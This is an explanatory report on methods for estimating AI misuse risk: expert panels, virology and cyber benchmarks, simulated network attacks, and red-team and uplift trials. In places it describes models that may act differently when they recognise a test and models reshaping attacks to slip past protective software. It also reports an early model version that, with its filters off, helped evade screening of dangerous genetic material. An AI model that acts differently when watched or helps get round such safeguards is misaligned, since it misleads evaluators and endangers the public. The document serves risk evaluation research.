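Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, ran the whole procedure on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, on topics such as water temperature and the commercial catch of coral trout. Monitoring programmes later supplied the true answers to 13 of them. Seventy-six people, divided at random into eight groups, completed the first round, and 58 stayed for the second.

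In both rounds, the median group's error score was about a quarter lower than the median individual's. Discussion also helped, since 36 of the 44 people who changed at least one best guess became more accurate overall. The groups' 80% ranges contained the true answer 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second. Pooling all 58 people produced a result about as good as the average small group's, so a panel gains little from having more than about ten people.

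The usual signs of expertise were poor guides to accuracy. Years of experience and self-rated knowledge made no important difference, and the most accurate and best-calibrated participants weren't among those whom colleagues had recommended. Participants had nominated 85 men and 37 women as experts, yet men's 80% ranges typically contained the truth only 61% of the time, compared with 81% for women, whose ranges were somewhat wider. An official who consults the most respected person in a field is therefore relying on reputation, which didn't predict accuracy here.

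The study had no control group, so some of the second-round improvement may have come from a second look at the questions rather than from the discussion. The questions also covered quantities that scientists measure every year, so participants could look up past values before answering. A panel on biological weapons has no such records. Two of the 14 questions proved ambiguous, even though the agencies that collect the data had reviewed them for clarity.

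### Weighting experts by their performance

In its standard form, IDEA weights every panellist equally. Roger Cooke's classical model, set out in 1991, instead gives more weight to people who have shown that they can estimate well. Researchers have since applied it to fisheries in the North American Great Lakes and to sea-level rise from melting ice sheets.

Experts first answer test questions from their own field, to which the analyst knows the answers or soon will. For each question, an expert gives three values, which she thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bands. If she is perfectly calibrated, the true answer will fall in these bands 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time, or on average 1, 9, 9 and 1 times over 20 questions.

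The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss those proportions by at least as much through bad luck. The analyst calculates

*2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)*

where *N* is the number of questions, *sᵢ* is the share of true answers that fell in each band and *pᵢ* is the share that should have, and then looks the result up in a standard table (the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom). Imagine that Anna's true answers fall 2, 8, 9 and 1. Her score is about 0.83, since luck could easily explain the difference. Ben's fall 5, 5, 5 and 5, which means that half of the true answers lay outside ranges he was 90% sure of. His score is about 0.00014.

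Calibration alone would reward someone who gave enormous ranges to every question. The second score, for information, therefore measures how concentrated an expert's estimates are compared with an even spread over a wide background range. The weight is then

*weight = calibration score × information score*

and it drops to zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. If Ben's information score is 3 and Anna's is 1, Anna still gets more than 99.9% of the weight, even before any cut-off. Calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands, while information scores usually differ much less, so an overconfident expert can't make up for it by being precise. It also means that one or two people can end up supplying almost the whole answer of a panel of ten.

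Hemming and colleagues cite Colson and Cooke's review of 73 expert panels as evidence that performance weights improve group judgements further. A well-known problem with such comparisons is that the weighted panel has an unfair advantage over one with equal weights if the analyst scores it on the same test questions used to set the weights. Colson and Cooke dealt with this by cross-validation, setting the weights on some of the questions and scoring the panel on the rest. This is a much better test, but splitting a set of 20 questions, for example, leaves few for either step, so both the weights and the scores become noisier. Cooke also had an obvious interest in the result, although anyone with access to the data could repeat the calculation.

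The more serious limitation is that even cross-validation shows only that good performance on some test questions predicts good performance on others. Researchers usually cannot score the panel on the quantity the study was meant to estimate, because they would not have needed a panel if they could obtain that value.

### Why test questions are scarce for unprecedented harms

A good test question comes from the expert's field, resembles the real question, and has an answer that the analyst can get but the expert doesn't already know. For a panel on ice sheets, the analyst can use unpublished measurements. For a cybersecurity panel, the analyst might use next quarter's count of reported ransomware attacks, which tests relevant judgement about an ordinary kind of harm.

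For an engineered pandemic, every candidate type of test question has a flaw. Specialists already know the few famous cases of biological terrorism, so questions about them test memory. Questions about natural outbreaks test epidemiology, and someone could answer those very well while knowing nothing about what terrorists want. The best questions may concern failed plots whose details are secret. Hemming and colleagues suggest practice questions about weather or share prices, which teach people how the procedure works but should not be used to choose bioterrorism experts.

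Waiting to see whether an attack happens doesn't help much either. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack at 1% and another at 0.1%, a tenfold difference that matters a great deal for policy. The first estimate implies an 82% chance of twenty years without an attack, and the second implies a 98% chance. If twenty years do pass without one, that evidence favours the second expert by a factor of only 1.2, so an analyst who had no idea whom to believe at the start would be almost as unsure afterwards.

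### Combining a panel's answers

*Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* distinguishes two ways to combine several probabilities into one: behavioural aggregation, in which the group works out a shared answer, and mathematical aggregation, in which a formula combines the separate answers. A forceful chairman cannot sway a formula, but someone has to choose which formula to use, and for rare events that choice can matter more than anything the panel discusses.

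Imagine that five experts put the chance of a catastrophic attack next year at 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 5% and 20%. The mean is about 5.3% and the median is 1%. A third option is the geometric mean of odds. The analyst converts each probability *p* into odds, *p/(1 − p)*, multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability, which comes to about 1.3%. The rules also react differently when one expert changes her mind:

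| Rule | Original panel | Highest answer rises to 40% | Lowest answer falls to 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.3% | 9.3% | 5.3% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% | 1.6% | 0.5% |

About three-quarters of the mean comes from the one expert who said 20%. The mean is still the right estimate if the analyst believes that exactly one of the five experts has the correct view but can't tell which. But if all five are making noisy guesses at the same figure, and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the mean will usually be too high and the geometric mean of odds is a better choice. However, a single expert who is wildly overconfident that nothing will happen can make the geometric mean too low, and if anyone answers exactly zero, the pooled answer is zero.

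The median does not depend on how extreme the outliers are. In the starfish example, using it would have removed most of the error without any discussion, since only one first-round answer was above 0.5. But an outlying answer would have just as little effect on the median if it came from the only panellist who understood the threat.

If the risk stayed the same each year, the mean would imply a 42% chance of at least one attack in a decade, and the median a chance of just under 10%. A government could reasonably respond very differently to those two figures, even though both come from the same five people, so the analyst should choose the rule for combining estimates before seeing them. Hemming and colleagues also advise publishing the individual estimates next to the combined one, which lets readers try another rule.

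Combining ranges raises a similar problem. Most IDEA studies average the panellists' lower ends, best guesses and upper ends separately. If one expert is sure that the figure lies between 1% and 3%, and another that it lies between 97% and 99%, this method gives a range of 49% to 51%, which neither believes. The alternative is to turn each expert's answer into a full probability distribution and average the distributions, which here would give two peaks. In their guide, Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the ranges did poorly against this alternative in large tests, including Colson and Cooke's. They still recommend averaging the ranges for now because it is quick, participants understand it, and it requires no assumptions about the shape of anyone's uncertainty.

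### Nuclear power and biological weapons

AI risk modellers most readily cite the nuclear industry as a precedent. Serious reactor accidents are too rare to estimate their frequency by counting, so engineers break an accident into a sequence of failures and ask specialists about those they can't measure. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years for NUREG-1150, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1990 risk assessment of five American nuclear plants.

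This shows that a regulator can build expert probabilities into serious decisions, but it is weaker evidence that the same approach will work for misuse. Many reactor parts, such as pumps and valves, have long maintenance records, so experts fill gaps in a risk model that already contains a lot of data. Misuse, unlike a reactor fault, involves an attacker who might study the safety assessment and look for a way around it. Plants also change slowly enough that a study can take years and still be useful. Even an ordinary three-round Delphi study takes three to four months, by which time the AI model that prompted it may have a more capable successor. Lorenz and Fritz propose panels of language models partly to avoid that delay.

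Biological weapons are closer to the problem of AI misuse, and experts disagreed about them long before anyone asked about language models. *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015) is a Delphi study published in *Science* while the United States was weighing the risks of some kinds of biological research. Policymakers needed to know how likely biological weapons were to threaten national security, and how likely someone was to misuse legitimate research to make them. Verified attacks are so rare that lawmakers often rely on expert opinion, according to an Ars Technica report on the study, reposted as *Risk* (2015). The panellists, who included people responsible for public policy on these weapons, differed widely in their opinions.

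Experts who disagree about the present chance of an attack will also tend to disagree about marginal risk. Suppose two experts both think a new model would double the yearly chance of an attack. If the first puts the present chance at 0.1% and the second at 10%, the first expects the model to add 0.1 percentage points of risk and the second expects it to add 10. They could agree about the model and still want opposite policies. More test results wouldn't settle their disagreement, because it is about terrorists and governments.

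A panel can avoid the difficulty by ranking threats instead of estimating their probabilities. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology* reports a more recent Delphi study in which experts tended to be most concerned about naturally occurring pathogens, then accidental releases of them, and then deliberate releases. That ranking may help a government set priorities, but, like the survey percentages, it can't be used in the risk chain.

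### Why panels include superforecasters

Hemming and colleagues divide expertise into knowledge of a subject, the ability to apply it to new circumstances, and the ability to express it accurately in numbers. A microbiologist may know a great deal about her subject but have very little skill at expressing it in numbers, because she has never had to decide whether a risk was 1% or 0.1%, or found out how often events she rated at 1% happened.

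Superforecasters are generalists with a strong measured record of accurate forecasts. They typically start with how often similar events have happened, then adjust for the details of the case. A specialist in bioterrorism is more likely to start with the details because she knows so many of them. Superforecasters are also less likely to have built a career on the threat in question. Past performance on closely related tasks is the best guide to who will estimate well, and most specialists have no such record, so adding superforecasters is an easy precaution.

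Researchers have combined subject experts and forecasters in several ways. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* draws on 46 specialists and 22 top generalist forecasters. For GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed one analyst's estimate and produced similar medians with high uncertainty. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) gave a panel of security experts a starting probability that professional forecasters had estimated.

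The case for relying on superforecasters is weakest for catastrophes that have never happened, where forecasts are most needed. Superforecasters earn the title on questions that resolve soon enough to be scored, such as elections and prices. That skill may carry over, but their record can't show that it does. As generalists, they may also miss a technical change that makes the historical frequency irrelevant, and a specialist may be the only person on the panel who notices it. If the two groups discuss the question before giving their final estimates, the specialist has a chance to explain the change. If they still disagree, reporting their estimates separately is more useful than averaging them, because readers can see which kind of knowledge each estimate depends on.

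## What do benchmarks and simulated attacks measure?

Experts who estimate how much a model would help an attacker usually start from its test scores. A score measures how often one version of a model completed a particular set of tasks under particular rules. Two well-known benchmarks, one in virology and one in computer security, show how much scores depend on those tasks and rules.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

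The Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting benchmark mentioned earlier, comes from the non-profit SecureBio. Virologists can't learn troubleshooting from textbooks alone, so the test should be harder than a factual quiz for a model that has only read a lot. Test-takers can answer in their own words or choose from a list. Someone has to judge the written answers, while a computer can mark the multiple-choice ones, but the listed options give clues.

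A model's score means little until people have taken the same test. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* compares models with specialists who answered only questions from the areas of virology they said they knew best. The specialists averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. However, o3 took the whole test, so a fairer comparison uses only the questions each specialist answered. On those questions, o3 outscored 94% of the specialists, the figure Bengio and colleagues cite, which is all but about two of roughly three dozen.

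The specialists' low average could mean that the questions are very hard, or that competent virologists would dispute some of the answers. If the answers are disputable, a model could gain marks just by agreeing with the people who wrote the test.

Scores have risen considerably since 2025. By May 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists. In a separate pre-release assessment, SecureBio found that one model did better than every other model it had tested. The test still distinguishes these models from those of 2025, but hardly from each other. If the 322 questions are a random sample and the models' errors are independent, a six-point gap between two models has a margin of error of about plus or minus 7.6 points. Comparing the models' answers question by question would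 give a more precise estimate.

The test doesn't show how much a model would help a person, though developers have cited such scores when adding safeguards and forecasters use the test as a milestone. Novices who took it with AI assistance scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times. They did better than the specialists but scored only about half as high as the latest models do alone. Some of that gap may come from differences between the models used.

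### Cybench and first solve time

In a capture-the-flag competition, teams attack deliberately flawed programs to find a hidden piece of text, called the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 professional-level tasks from four such competitions. A model scores 1 if it finds the flag and 0 if it doesn't, so nobody has to judge the quality of its answer.

This all-or-nothing rule doesn't show how close a model came, so Zhang and colleagues also divided each task into subtasks, such as identifying the file that contains a flaw. In one example, GPT-4o got four of five subtasks right, including the last, finding the flag, so it scored 0.8 for the subtasks and 1 for the flag. It had guidance, because each subtask question indicated what to look for next. A separate unguided score measures what the model can do without those questions.

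Cybench ranks tasks by first solve time, which is how long the first human team took to solve each one in competition. These times run from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In 2024, unguided models solved no task with a first solve time above 11 minutes, but most attempts at tasks below that limit succeeded. First solve time therefore predicted which tasks would be hard for models. It also made Cybench convenient for expert panels, including the one that Murray, Papadatos and colleagues ran.

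First solve time is an odd human baseline because it describes the fastest team, and a typical professional might take much longer. It can also overstate a task's difficulty if the strongest teams worked on other tasks first.

The 2024 scores came from models that are long out of date, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Results on similar puzzles suggest that Cybench can no longer separate the best models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, keeps its own collection of such puzzles. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in one suite on every attempt. Each task would take a human expert eight hours or more. A model that good might still fail a few Cybench tasks, but a difference of one or two tasks out of 40 is very weak evidence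 that one model is better than another.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Capture-the-flag tasks test one skill at a time, whereas an intruder in a company's network has to use many skills in sequence. To test this, AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a corporate network and a 32-step attack on it, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the attack, though this estimate is less reliable than Cybench's recorded times.

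Each run has a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Evaluators count both complete takeovers and the average number of steps. These are the published counts for 2026:

| Reported in | Model | Complete takeovers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | AISI |
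| April | GPT-5.4 | 0 of 10 | AISI |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | AISI |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | AISI |

In July, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that anyone can download. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 took over the network in one of ten runs, while the strongest closed models, whose weights are private, succeeded in six or seven.

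Ten runs is a small sample, so the gap between three and six successes could be luck. If two models each had a 45% chance of success on every run, their totals would differ by at least three about a quarter of the time. Average steps are more informative because every run contributes to them. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16, a difference that the takeover counts alone only weakly supported. The later version of Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before, so the later version's improvement is less likely to be luck.

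A low success rate may also matter more than it seems to, because an attacker can try again:

*chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

Here *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If Kimi K3's true rate is one in ten, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one takeover. The formula holds only if the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures. The second assumption is reasonable only on a network without defenders.

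### Zero Energy, the harder successor

AISI has since built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 1, 2026) reports results from the hardest, Zero Energy, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An unrelated fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

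The two successful models differed in speed and cost. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Headlines about a five-hour break-in refer to the fastest run. When two models both succeed every time, only time and cost distinguish their results.

### What the ranges leave out

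The model starts The Last Ones with access to the network, so its score doesn't measure how often it could gain access to a real company's network. The range also has no active defenders and little of the software that companies use to detect intruders, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access.

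Adding defenders to the simulation could change the result greatly. Suppose a model always completes the 32 steps when there are no defenders. If defenders had a 10% chance of stopping it at each step, it would complete about 3% of its attempts. If they had a 2% chance, it would complete about 52%. Either chance of being stopped is plausible for some companies, and the simulation can't show which is more realistic. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government assessment from March 2026 that models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, which would favour attentive defenders.

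Zero Energy partly fills this gap because it runs automated protection on its machines. But no person or AI system responds to the alerts, and the network has none of the cloud services that most organisations now use. It also lacks real users and old, neglected systems, which probably makes it harder to attack than many real networks, because an attacker can often exploit a careless employee or a forgotten server.

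Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, included some defences in their simulated networks, such as decoy machines that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them. The AI systems they tested set off decoys and left other warning signs, but they also altered their attacks to get past protective software, so the defences didn't stop them completely.

### Why evaluators use these tests anyway

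An evaluator can reset a simulated network and run exactly the same test again, whereas a panel of experts can't forget what it has already discussed. Evaluators can therefore compare different models, or versions of one model, on the same test. AISI found the improvement in Mythos Preview only because it tested the model again after a test in April.

Tests are also fast enough to influence a release. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access on October 26, delivered preliminary findings four days later, and sent its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. An ordinary Delphi study would still have been in its first month by then. Running a test can also be cheap. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company cost about £65 in early 2026, although designing and building a range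 costs far more.

Outsiders can check some of the results. Zhang and colleagues published Cybench's tasks and code, with a script that solves each task, so anyone can confirm that the tasks can be solved and rerun a model on them. Liu and colleagues also published their ranges. AISI keeps The Last Ones private, which prevents other researchers from repeating its tests but protects it from one of the most common sources of error in scores.

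### When scores are too high

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include a test's tasks or their solutions. The model can then recall an answer it could not have worked out. Zhang and colleagues tried to limit this in Cybench by using tasks from recent competitions, nearly half of which appeared after the training cutoffs of all but one of the models they tested. This no longer protects the benchmark, because developers have since had years to collect the published solutions, deliberately or not.

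OpenAI had the same concern about ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because older flaws might have appeared in the models' training data, the company built a new version using flaws from the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release.

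Contamination may not explain all of that 61-point gap, since the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. To check, evaluators could run both versions on a model whose training ended before either set of flaws became public. If that model scored about the same on both, the sets would be similarly hard, and recall would be the likely reason for GPT-6 Astra's better score on the older set.

Capture-the-flag puzzles also reveal that a flaw exists and roughly where to look, whereas a real attacker has to search systems that may contain nothing useful. Liu and colleagues measured how much such information helps. GPT-5.5, working through OpenAI's coding tool Codex, exploited 16.1% of the flaws in their web applications when it received only an address and 33.0% when it received more specific hints. For attacks inside a network, hints raised its success rate from 31.7% to 46.3%.

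The same model had succeeded on every attempt at five of AISI's six longest puzzles. The two studies used different token budgets and software, so comparing them doesn't isolate how much easier puzzles are, but a reader who knew only the puzzle results would probably have expected a much more capable attacker.

Sometimes the test itself is faulty. A mistake in Zero Energy's network settings let the Astra models reach protected systems without first breaking into the machines they were supposed to go through. AISI says the models still had no login credentials. It plans to fix the fault and to test models from both outside and inside the network. Until then, nobody knows how many of the 23 successes depended on the mistake. If the same mistake was present when GPT-5.6 Sol failed, it can't explain why the newer models did so much better.

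AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That reasonably describes the models' skills, since AISI could have given them better tools or a human partner. But it would be wrong to treat the results as a minimum for the models' success rate on the range AISI meant to build, or against a company with a security team.

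### When scores are too low

Saturation happens when models solve so much of a test that it can't measure further improvement. The clearest example is AISI's narrow cyber suite, which AISI uses to estimate the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in this suite because, without the limit, they succeed too often for it to calculate that length. To keep the trend measurable, AISI therefore deliberately understates what the models can do. Only six tasks in the suite take a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12, so estimates for the best models depend heavily on a few tasks.

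The usual remedy is a harder test, but models are quickly mastering these too. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes three newer biology tests in which a model must carry out a task instead of answering questions. Every model beat the median human expert on all three tests, and some got perfect scores on every run of one task. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the test, called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The first Astra model had come out in September.

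Some harder tests still leave room for improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests where models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones. Such small differences could be chance, but they may also mean that human judgments of difficulty no longer predict which challenges models fail, as they did for Cybench in 2024.

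Weak capability elicitation, or under-elicitation, also lowers scores. A model that runs out of tokens fails the task even if it was about to succeed. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested this by giving models budgets far above the usual ones. For each budget they calculated

*success at budget t = share of runs that solved the task using t tokens or fewer*

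and plotted the results as a curve. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the test hasn't found the model's limit.

The effect of a larger token budget varied widely between subjects. On a set of very difficult mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by 11.7 percentage points on average, though the set contained only 12 problems. On a medical benchmark, a budget more than 600 times the usual one raised scores by 0.3 points. Cyber tasks were among those where scores rose most reliably. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

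Three of the five models tested on The Last Ones were also still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues think Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so because it was unable to get further, and the later version of Mythos Preview because it had already completed most of the steps.

Testing models with a low token budget can hide progress between generations, since newer models tend to make better use of extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of performance against token budget. Its low end shows what someone with little money could do, and its high end shows what a government might do.

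Generous testing can also overstate risk. In part of the study, models could answer repeatedly and were told each time whether they were right. Repeated attempts raised scores on a test of expert knowledge by 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. A hacker gets similar feedback automatically, by seeing whether a break-in works. Someone growing a virus may wait days or weeks to learn that the advice was wrong, so a biology score obtained with instant feedback would exaggerate how much the model could help them.

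A fixed list of correct answers can also leave successes uncounted. The systems that Liu and colleagues tested found flaws that weren't on the benchmark's list, including some previously unreported flaws in popular software. These discoveries would matter to a defender, but they don't raise a score that counts only the listed flaws.

### Safeguards and models that recognise a test

A model might also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. It could refuse a request it would otherwise have accepted, which would make it look less dangerous than it is. It could also help with an attack because the target is obviously fake, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. More realistic tests should reduce the problem, but a company network without any employees is a strong clue that the model is being tested.

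Safeguards affect scores more visibly, because a model that refuses a question usually gets no marks for it, even if it knows the answer. For example, a model that refuses 60% of a test and gets 70% of the rest right scores 28%. In one assessment, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two biology benchmarks. They outscored the newer model under test on the questions they did answer, so their raw scores would have greatly understated their knowledge.

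AISI turned off the Astra models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy, which is the right choice for measuring what the models can do. A criminal using the public version would face refusals and monitoring. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around these safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Those percentages depend on which attempts OpenAI chose, and an attacker would look for ones that work.

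The best remedy so far is to test the same model with and without its safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* compares the version intended for launch with one without safeguards. Developers can train a model to refuse and also run separate filters around it, and SecureBio tested further combinations of these safeguards for GPT-6.2 Astra. With the filters off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading the screening meant to catch dangerous orders of genetic material. With full safeguards on, every version refused them, so the filters had been blocking most of these requests to the early version. Testing only the launch version would have missed this weakness. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request even without the filters.

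## What do red teams and trials with human participants measure?

Red-team exercises and human uplift trials test people using a model, whereas benchmarks and cyber ranges mostly test a model working alone. This matters because someone who wants to misuse a model has to ask good questions, notice wrong answers and act on the right ones.

### How an expert red-team exercise works

The organisers, who may work for the developer or a contractor, begin by recruiting testers. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 exercises carried out by people and 190 automated methods. The human testers ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals. An exercise on weapons needs specialists, often both scientists who can tell whether a procedure would work and former police, military or intelligence staff who know how plots fail.

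The organisers then write instructions, which may name the harm to look for, forbid certain actions and set a format for reporting. They also choose which version of the model to provide and which safeguards to leave on. Feffer and colleagues found time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks.

A tester usually picks each question after reading the model's last answer. If a chemist spots a mistake, she can point it out and see whether the model corrects it, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow. She may also abandon a topic because she thinks it's harmless. Afterwards, the testers or a separate panel rate the model's answers, and the organisers write a verdict, typically on whether the model crosses a threshold set by the developer.

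A red team's findings depend partly on expert judgement. Specialists decide what to try, so they can miss abilities they didn't think to look for. They also decide how alarming an answer is. Suppose a model describes ten steps and gets one wrong. One specialist may call the answer useless, while another may expect a determined person to find the mistake within a week.

### Amazon's tests of Nova 2.0 Lite

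Developers often publish a system card with a new model, describing the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) is a report of this kind.

For cyberattacks, a red team used Hack The Box, a platform with simulated company networks. The testers first let the model work alone, then gave it more context where it had failed, and finally worked alongside it. Krishna and colleagues report a marginal improvement in cloud security, within 10% of a human baseline, and conclude that the model stayed below Amazon's threshold. They don't say how many people tested it, how long they spent or how the baseline was measured.

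Amazon worked with a company called Nemesys Insights on a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which Krishna and colleagues summarise in a paragraph. They report that the study had nearly 800 participants, and that the model stayed below the overall threshold and gave meaningful help only with planning radiological attacks. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring.

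Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) probably describe the same study in much more detail in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They don't name their model, but they too worked for Amazon and Nemesys and found a problem only in the radiological domain. They count 527 participants, and neither paper explains why the participant counts differ.

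Amazon and Nemesys invited more than 7,000 people, and over 2,000 registered. Most of those who qualified had taken at least one relevant college course but hadn't completed a degree in the subject. Each participant spent six hours writing an attack plan for a fictional attacker, using either the model or an ordinary search engine. Some who had started without the model later spent four hours revising their plans with it. Sixty-seven specialists then graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model, and each plan received four to six reviews.

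Gupta and colleagues report these results for plans that people wrote or revised with the model. The two middle columns give each specialist group's average estimate of the chance that a plan would deliver the weapon (or, in the nuclear case, the material).

| Domain | Plans with expert-level instructions | Scientists' estimate | Security specialists' estimate | Study's threshold | Material uplift |
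|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | 23% | 55% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | 25% | 26% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | 25% | 7% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | 14% | 17% | No |

The thresholds are based on past plots. Of 387 known chemical plots, 214 (about 55%) led to someone using the agent, compared with 3 of 42 radiological plots (7%). The chemical plans, at 11%, would therefore have exceeded the radiological threshold. A domain where past attackers mostly failed is easier to flag as dangerous. This may be sensible, but it means the verdicts depend on the thresholds as well as on the model.

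The results also depend on which experts Amazon asked. The scientists put the average chance that a biological plan would cause mass casualties at 2.6%, while the security specialists put it at 19.6%. The study used the lower figure, which was below its 4% threshold, although the average of the two, 11.1%, would have been above it. Using the lower figure is defensible because a plan that fails scientifically fails altogether, but it also makes a result above the threshold less likely.

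Neither paper says which safeguards were on while participants used the model. Krishna and colleagues treat the low chemical, biological and nuclear results as confirmation that Amazon's existing safety systems work. That follows only if those systems were on. If they were, the results show little about what someone could do after getting around them. After the study, Amazon trained the model on examples aimed at the radiological weakness, and Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a repeat test.

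### Exercises without a comparison group

Most red-team reports contain even less information about uplift. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) criticize these reports for rarely including a baseline for what motivated people could do with ordinary tools such as web search. They also say that exercises tend to end as soon as the model produces harmful content, without testing whether a user could act on it.

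Amazon's chemical results show why a comparison group matters. Specialists thought 69% of the plans made with the model contained expert-level instructions, which a red team with no comparison group might have reported as a serious danger. But compared with a search engine, the model didn't improve the plans enough to meet the study's test for material uplift.

That test was strict, however. The improvement had to be statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, and at least a tenth of the scoring range. It also had to appear in both new and revised plans. Vaccaro and colleagues want more lenient corrections in safety research, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. The model in Amazon's study could therefore still have given some help, despite the finding of "no material uplift".

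A red team exercise can include a comparison group. In an earlier RAND study that Gupta and colleagues describe, 15 teams planned biological attacks, some with a language model and the internet and others with only the internet. RAND found no significant difference in the quality of their plans, but with so few teams, the study was likely to detect only a very large difference. Some questions don't need a comparison group. For example, a tester can find out whether a filter stops a forbidden request by making the request.

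Red teams are most useful for finding problems that no fixed test contains. A red-teamer who notices an odd answer can pursue it, and evaluators can later turn what she finds into a benchmark question or a trial task. Gupta and colleagues value red-teaming for this kind of discovery, but they don't think it can establish by itself that a model gives material uplift to a population of non-experts. A red team's failure to find anything is even weaker evidence. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

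### Which attacker the testers represent

Suppose five virologists spend two weeks with a model and produce a workable plan. A government laboratory might learn from this that the model could save it some time. It would say little about a lone student, who might not have known what to ask. Zhang argues that evaluators often leave such assumptions unstated, and proposes that they describe the attacker in advance by six attributes:

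- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the field
- organisational capacity
- operational infrastructure, such as equipment and facilities
- money
- time

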